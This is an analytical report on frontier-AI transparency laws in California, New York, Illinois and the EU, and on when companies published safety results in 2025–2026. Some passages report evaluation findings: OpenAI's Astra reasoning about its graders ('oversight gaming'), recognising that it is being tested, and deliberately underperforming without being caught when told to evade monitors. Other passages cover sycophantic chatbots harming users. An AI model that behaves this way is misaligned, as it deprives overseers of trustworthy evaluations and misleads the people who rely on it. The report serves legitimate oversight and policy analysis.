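The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including both the original run and later training. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model no later than the moment it deploys the model. The same deadline applies when it substantially modifies an old one. The publication lag must therefore be zero or negative. The basic report is little more than a label, with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of four things:

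- their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else they did to follow their own safety framework.

A company may put all of this in its system card. Because the law requires only summaries, a large developer could probably comply by publishing a paragraph on each risk, without scores. The law encourages companies to match industry best practice but does not require it.

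SB 53's definition of "deploy" settles what counts as a release, which the voluntary pledges had left open. A developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. It doesn't matter what the developer charges or what it calls the release. If SB 53 had applied in early 2025, and if the models were above the computing threshold, OpenAI could not have sold deep research to Pro subscribers for 23 days without a report. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a form of evaluation, but that would have been hard to argue after it gave the model to all its free users. Small A/B tests are harder to classify, because companies run them to evaluate a candidate model.

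SB 53 is weakest on updates to existing models because it does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report, so each company sets its own standard. A change to a model's personality that does not affect its knowledge of virology would probably not count. On that reading, OpenAI could have released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o under SB 53 without publishing anything.

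Companies may remove information from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Some assessments never become public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of a model, normally every three months, and this summary is exempt from the state's public records law.

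The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, and covers failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, and breaching the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

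SB 53 does not require companies to test for sycophancy because of how it defines a catastrophic risk. The model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A sycophantic chatbot harms people in separate conversations. If it encouraged a hundred users to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, that would be a hundred separate incidents, none of them of a listed kind.

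A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company might give a sycophancy limit legal force by writing it into that document. xAI did something similar in its August 2025 framework, which limited how often a model could lie in a test. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a court might disregard anything else in it, and no company has much reason to add a sycophancy limit just to test this.

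### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's reporting rules almost word for word. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, deadline, report contents, grounds for redaction and definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not cover sycophancy either.

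New York's penalties are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Another difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could, for instance, require scores where the law requires summaries. It probably could not require sycophancy scores, since any new requirement has to fit the law's purpose of managing catastrophic risk.

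Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the transparency report is again due "before or concurrently with" deployment. The fines match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can seek them.

Illinois made two additions that affect published results. The first, a small one, requires companies to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This should make it easier to compare models and to notice when a company changes an old figure without announcing it.

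The second is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that lawmakers had postponed the bill's date from 2027, and that other amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about who could conduct audits and what they should include.

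The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor sees the documents without redactions and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material departures. The audit covers the transparency reports as well as the framework, so an auditor could establish whether a company had published its results on time and had good grounds for its redactions. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the report to the state, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also describes.

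The start date for the Illinois reports is less clear. The Senate's version delays the framework until 2028 but gives no separate date for the transparency report, which suggests the reports would start in January 2027. The date will matter little, since any company selling a model across the United States already has to publish one for California.

A federal law could override all three laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement that companies have a safety framework or let outsiders verify it, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

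### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

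A company can meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators will then presume that it complies with the law as long as it follows the code. The code's section on testing, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, provides for two documents, each for a different audience.

The first is a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. A signatory must submit it by the time it places the model on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, but it must meanwhile send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

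The Model Report contains much of the information that company system cards have left out. It must give all the evaluation results relevant to a systemic risk and explain how each test worked and how the company scored it. It must compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues had asked companies to publish. It also includes the system prompt and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator could use these examples to judge whether a grader was mistaking politeness for flattery.

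The second document is a summary for the public, for which the chapter's requirements are much weaker. Companies have to publish one only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and there is no deadline. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. A company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that it can show is as safe as one already assessed. People in Europe may therefore learn more from the report a company publishes for California than from anything it publishes for Europe.

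### Whether the European code reaches sycophancy

The code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to sycophancy, but sycophancy does not fit it neatly. Manipulating people usually means steering them towards someone else's goal, whereas a sycophantic model supports what the user already thinks or wants. A regulator could argue that flattery serves the company's goal by keeping people talking to a chatbot, but it would have to show that the flattery did this and that the harm was serious.

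The rest of the chapter contains a better argument. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health and risks from false content. The chapter lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of risk, and defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others". A chatbot that regularly tells people their mistakes are correct would meet that definition, even without any intent to deceive.

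However, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and flattery is not. Small, cheap models also flatter people, and GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025 without any leap in ability. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting also urged the Commission to limit these duties to risks at the frontier of capability. A signatory could therefore reasonably leave everyday flattery out of its Model Report. It would be harder to justify leaving out the risk that a model draws large numbers of users deeper into delusions over long conversations, because that risk affects public mental health and may well grow with the model's capabilities.

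The code is clearer about what happens after a release. A signatory that learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model has led to serious harm to even one person's physical or mental health must normally tell the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. A single injury can also trigger a report under SB 53, but only if it results from a loss of control over the model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and flattery involves neither. Under the code, a company could therefore have to report a breakdown that its chatbot's agreement helped to cause, even if it had never run a sycophancy test. The chapter does not require the company to tell the public.

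| Law | Deadline | Who sees the results | What they contain | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (since January 2026) | Before or at deployment | The public; the state alone for internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Before or at deployment | The public; the state alone for internal use | As in California, but the state may add requirements | Not covered |
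| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Before or at deployment; 30 days for audits | The public; the state alone for internal use | As in California, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit | Not covered |
| EU code, Model Report | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | Full results, methods and sample outputs | Arguable for severe cases |
| EU code, public summary | None | The public | High-level description of results and safeguards | Only if the Model Report covers it |

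### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law.

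According to Gallagher, the group argues that a "High" rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI opened its safety report by announcing that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, found no ambiguity in the passage.

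Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, its defence relied on the absence of long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. A cautious company would have applied the safeguards until it could measure that ability reliably. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, so an honest misreading would offer little protection. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that it had followed the framework, correctly interpreted.

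No court appears to have heard the argument, so companies have no ruling to guide their next release. California's attorney general, the only person who can bring a case, does not seem to have announced a penalty, a lawsuit or a decision to drop the matter, though there could be a private investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

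The fine would not do much financial harm either. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year at the time. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. If a company were found to have broken a safety law, the damage to its reputation and later lawsuits would probably harm it more than the fine.

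The affair gives some support to compulsory publication, because outsiders built their case from a concession in OpenAI's own report. They would have had far less evidence if the company had released the model with only a blog post.

### What a binding framework does to the promises

A law that makes a company follow its own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less in it. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She says it is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the older policy, which the state cannot enforce.

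Under the law, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If only the thin document counts as the framework, Anthropic can rewrite the detailed one without having to publish or explain the changes.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

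His point matters to anyone who relies on published results. If a bad score forces a company to stop work while its competitors carry on, its staff have a strong motive to conclude that the score is not so bad. Removing the requirement to stop may produce more candid reports. It also lets a company report a serious danger and go ahead anyway, so readers get better information, but that information no longer constrains the company's decision. Gallagher considers this the worse arrangement. She has a point, though a pause was never very secure protection when it depended on how the company interpreted its own tests.

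### What the companies must publish, and when

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the frameworks that the main developers had in force in November 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its own, and others may have done the same.

| Promise | Must results be public? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Yes, in Risk Reports that cover all its models together | Not tied to each release; system cards come "alongside" models |
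| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes, for frontier models | "With each frontier model release" |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, embedded evaluators (September 2026) | No such duty reported | No date reported |
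| White House accord (September 2026) | No such duty reported | No date reported |

Anthropic can release a new model between Risk Reports, so customers who want its safety test results at launch still depend on the system card.

OpenAI's promise is the firmest of the five frameworks on timing, but it lets the company decide what counts as a frontier model, and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google can keep that promise without publishing the results.

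For catastrophic risks, the gaps in these frameworks matter less than they did in 2025, because California now sets a publication deadline for every large developer whose models pass the threshold. The gaps still matter a lot for sycophancy, which the law leaves to the companies. The frameworks mostly cover severe dangers, and none clearly promises customers a sycophancy score before a rollout.

The September pledges are about access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to taking them in. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see a bad result while there was still time to act on it, unlike readers of a system card published on release day. In December 2025, the attorneys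 general had asked that outside testers be allowed to publish their findings without the company's permission. The reported pledges do not settle whether the evaluators may do this, and the benefit to the public depends on it.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the reported terms don't require companies to publish test results or the auditor's findings. Illinois, by contrast, will require large frontier developers to post at least a redacted copy of their audits on their websites.

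## 2026: how recent releases compare with the promises

In 2026, OpenAI and Google mostly published safety results on the day they released a model, as far as the dates can be established. Neither published a full set of results before a major release. xAI published its results late, and Google did not publish a separate safety report for one powerful upgrade, to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode.

### The release record

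| Release | First availability | Safety results | Publication lag | Length and outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade (Google) | 12 February | None of its own | No report | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February | 19 February | 0 days | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 8 July | Apparently after release; date unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6, August versions (OpenAI) | 6 August | 6 August | 0 days | Unclear |
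| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August | Apparently after release; date unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | 3 September | 0 days | Long web page; outside tests of prompt injection |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September, to vetted security specialists | 13 October | 13 days from the preview | 14-page card and 217-page report; outside tests in three risk areas |
| GPT-6 Luna update (OpenAI) | 29 October | 29 October | 0 days | Unclear |

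OpenAI came closest to early publication when it released some cyberattack figures for Astra two days before the model's release. It also added an appendix on GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September, about two weeks before free ChatGPT users got Luna, though other customers may have had it sooner.

The table leaves out Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3, Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because it is unclear when their safety documents appeared or, in some cases, whether they have any. The same goes for Gemini 4 Neon, which appears with a separate cybersecurity version in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for late 2026. Their omission is not evidence that the companies published late.

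Some of the companies' own records make lags hard to calculate. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's safety summaries, gives one "published or updated" date for each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the date is 27 June 2025. Anyone who took this for the first publication would calculate a lag of

6 + 30 + 31 + 27 = 94 days,

when the first card had in fact appeared after 22. The list gives 13 October for Argon, and an earlier version can't be ruled out. But Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's safety work on the model that same day, so the date is probably right.

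### Google's Deep Think upgrade

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before it answers. The version Google released on 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, according to Gallagher. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", and this seems clearly to have been one. When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. Google had reported those three months earlier in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. When asked again, Google said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe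 to launch, but it does not appear to have published them.

A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher suspects that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing fits, but Google said otherwise, and no public evidence settles the question. California's reporting law had taken effect in January, and it required Google to publish a report on 12 February if Deep Think was a new frontier model.

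Google's first answer was weak even if it was right about the underlying model. A safety test measures what a model can do under particular conditions, including how long it reasons, so a mode that reasons for longer can be more dangerous than the same model answering quickly. OpenAI had made this point in its card for o1, where, as Samadi notes, it called its results a lower bound on the risk because longer runs or better prompting might bring out more ability.

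There are fair objections to demanding a new report whenever a benchmark score jumps. ARC-AGI-2 consists of symbolic puzzles, and a model might get much better at them without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon. Companies may also tune their models for well-known benchmarks. These are reasons to guess that the dangerous abilities have not changed much, but finding out requires tests, which Google says it ran.

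Google DeepMind published a card for the previous version of Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on 1 August 2025, but its list of cards has no entry for Deep Think in Gemini 3. A gain this large should lead to new tests with public results. If the tests found little change, the company could have published a short page listing the repeated tests with the old and new scores.

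### The Argon preview

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and opened it to security specialists in its Fairwind programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google published prices and performance scores that day, including 77.9% on a test of long software-engineering tasks. The preview started without a safety document, and the safety results followed 13 days later.

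Google said it had restricted access because of Argon's hacking ability. It was collecting feedback from early testers while adjusting the model's safeguards, and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release.

This is a much better reason for a delay than Google had in 2025, when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" but gave it to every free user. Google had vetted the Fairwind members, who could not get access just by buying a subscription, so it is reasonable to treat the preview as a test and not a public release. It is unclear exactly when ordinary customers first got Argon, but Google's 13 October card described where the model would be available, including the Gemini app, so the results probably came out with general access or before it.

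After testing Argon, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching its thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It also could not rule out a third threshold, for a model that might undermine or evade human oversight. Google had concluded that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of its critical levels. Argon was restricted because of its hacking ability, so its first outside users had good reason to want this information on 30 September. Google may have given it to them privately, but a short interim summary would have made it public.

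Google has nevertheless become quicker to publish detailed reports. In May 2025, it planned only one per model family, and the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* scheduled the next one for after general availability. Argon's 217-page safety report came out two weeks after the first outsiders began using the model.

OpenAI's "dots", a line of always-on agents, have no card of their own either. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about them to the Astra card, explaining that they run on Astra and use existing capabilities. This avoids repetition, but an agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that waits for questions, and customers would have to know that its safety information is at the end of another product's card.

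### The revised Astra card

OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9 September, six days after the release. The change log has two entries for that date. Both are about how readers should understand the results, and neither lists new scores.

The first entry covers alignment. At launch, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It cited a new set of tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In the revision, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and explained how its "honeypot" test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

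The connection with training matters because a model can do well on a test it has practised for. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand situations in which it finds a password and must not use it, then tests it on a hundred more of the same kind. A perfect score would show that the model had learned to leave passwords alone, but would be poor evidence that it would also stay out of an unlocked server. A test built after training, around a different temptation, would give better evidence of how the model behaves in new situations.

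The second entry is about "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored when it should be doing the task. OpenAI renamed the section to stress that the company can count only the metagaming a model writes in its chain of thought. It defined a worse form, "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. It also added examples and removed a "metric comparison plot" to reduce confusion.

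People who relied on the first version of the card had some wrong health scores, which OpenAI corrected on 22 September, and too little warning about the alignment results. A business that had let Astra work unsupervised because of those results should have reconsidered after 9 September, or at least tried the model on its own tasks. Some readers may never have seen the caveats, because OpenAI also published the card's opening summary as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September. That page lacks the revised card's sentence directing readers to the limits of the alignment tests, which include "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

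On 22 September, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, with a note in the main text. The change makes models harder to compare, because readers now have to check which version of a test produced each score.

OpenAI handled the corrections fairly well. It dated and described each one, unlike xAI, which changed its Grok 4 card in 2025 without altering the date. OpenAI had also published some unwelcome results on the first day. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and when told to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. The change log's main weakness is that it does not reproduce what OpenAI removed, so a reader who had cited the deleted plot could no longer point to it.

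The revision is consistent with OpenAI's promise to publish fuller results "at launch", but it strengthens the case for publishing sooner. If the card had come out on 28 August, OpenAI could have made the same six-day correction by 3 September, and every customer would have started with the improved version.

### Whether longer reports help

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than twelve times as long as the 17-page model card Google released in April 2025 in response to critics. The report has sections on independent outside tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Its assessment of the thresholds for loss of control has no such section, though this is perhaps the area where a company's own judgment is hardest to check.

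Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating, because he often could not tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of choosing its comparisons selectively, and wrote that sycophancy was the clearest case. Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always did better. Google has begun to report on sycophancy, but in a form that makes progress hard to judge.

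A hypothetical example shows how such a choice can mislead without a single false number. Lower scores are better here:

| Model | First sycophancy test | Second sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 5 | 5 |
| Older model A | 4 | 9 |
| Older model B | 8 | 3 |

The new model beats B but loses to A on the first test, and the reverse is true on the second. A company that reported only the two wins would seem to have improved on both tests.

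Samadi, who compared eight safety documents in June, argues that safety reports should be judged by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured ability to a risk threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. A very long report can hide that reasoning. He considers Meta's report on Muse Spark a strong example of this structure. Meta disclosed that the model had probably reached its high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards, then explained why it judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI service. A year earlier, Meta had covered all severe risks from Llama 4 in one page without figures. The decision to release Muse Spark depends on the safeguards working, and readers must still rely on Meta's evidence that they do.

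### Three attempts to score the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a scoring scheme for the eight commitments of 2023 and applied it to the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was just over 50%.

The team counted only what companies had publicly disclosed. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would score zero, the same as a company with no security. This method is reasonable for scoring a promise to publish, because an unpublished report doesn't fulfil that promise, but it is less suitable for a promise to protect model weights.

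*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly, with 100 indicators that range from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Because the index scores only disclosure, a company can do well by describing its data and computing in detail, whatever its safety tests found.

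The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the overall results and the two areas closest to the publication promises:

| Company | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
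|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

Every company except Meta did better on sharing information than on assessing risk. The comparison is rough because information sharing also covers topics such as lobbying and answering the institute's survey. Small differences in the overall grades also mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff.

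Some of the reviewers' reasons can be checked against the companies' documents. They criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its testing, especially the lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 is consistent with this criticism, listing weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as the subjects of its dual-use tests. The institute also recommended that OpenAI assess a model's risks before wide internal use rather than after. By September, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block internal use of Astra, followed by a period of restricted access. It attributed its tighter controls to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability, so the index may not have influenced the change.

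Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and change. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as protecting safeguards from users who retrain the model. But it could publish safety tests as easily as any other developer, and has more reason to do so before release, because it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their scores.

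The three rankings put different companies first because they measure different things. OpenAI led on documented compliance with the White House pledge, IBM on disclosure in general, and Anthropic on the experts' view of its safety practices. IBM was not among the nine companies in the safety index, so its score of 95 cannot be compared with Anthropic's C+. The rankings are most consistent on xAI, which did badly on both of the later indices.

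The safety index has an indicator for outside testing before release. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' practice with the European code, which calls for qualified independent evaluators unless the company cannot find any or the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one. Those evaluators should have adequate access, for example to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This is a higher standard than including a section on outside testing in a report. None of the 37 indicators measures publication lag, so a developer could improve its grade while publishing every result a month late. None of them names sycophancy either.

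The grades are also too old to use for judging the year's biggest releases. The evidence behind them ends three months before Astra's release and nearly four months before Argon's, and in late 2026 the institute's home page still listed the summer edition.

### Promises kept, broken and impossible to judge

| Promise | Evidence from 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: publish findings "with each frontier model release" | Astra's card came out on release day | Kept for Astra |
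| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Z.ai had none by June 2026; the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one | Broken by Z.ai, and apparently by Mistral |
| Google: run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Google says it tested Deep Think, without publishing results | Cannot be verified |
| White House signatories: publish reports on significant new models | Reports on Astra and Argon; none specifically on the Deep Think upgrade | Published for the two flagships; lateness cannot be judged |
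| Seoul signatories: report each model's capabilities and limitations | xAI's cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 apparently came after release | Lateness cannot be judged |
| Anthropic: a system card "alongside each model release" | Date of the Opus 5.5 card unclear | Undecided |

The clearest breach is of the only joint promise with a deadline. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, still had not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline it had accepted. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one either, but they broke no promise because they had not signed. A ranking that gives all three companies low marks does not show this difference.

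Google is harder to judge. If the upgraded Deep Think was a significant new model, the White House pledge required a report on it. Google could argue that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card was that report, and that publishing it seven days later was not late because the pledge set no deadline. If the upgrade was the old model in a new mode, the pledge may not have applied. Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations and its model cards contain summaries, but it doesn't say when it will publish either. The extra Deep Think evaluations don't seem to be in any of these documents.

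xAI published the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards late, but this broke neither joint pledge, because xAI had signed only the Seoul pledge, which sets no deadline for publishing test results. The delay may still have breached California's law if the models were above the computing threshold and xAI had not published a transparency report elsewhere by release day.

Gallagher proposes taking the writing of safety standards away from the companies, as the United States does with accounting rules, which an independent board writes under a federal regulator. She acknowledges policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to settle the best technical standards. This is a serious difficulty in defining an acceptable score on a cyberattack or sycophancy test, but it hardly applies to a publication date, which a company can easily state and anyone can check.
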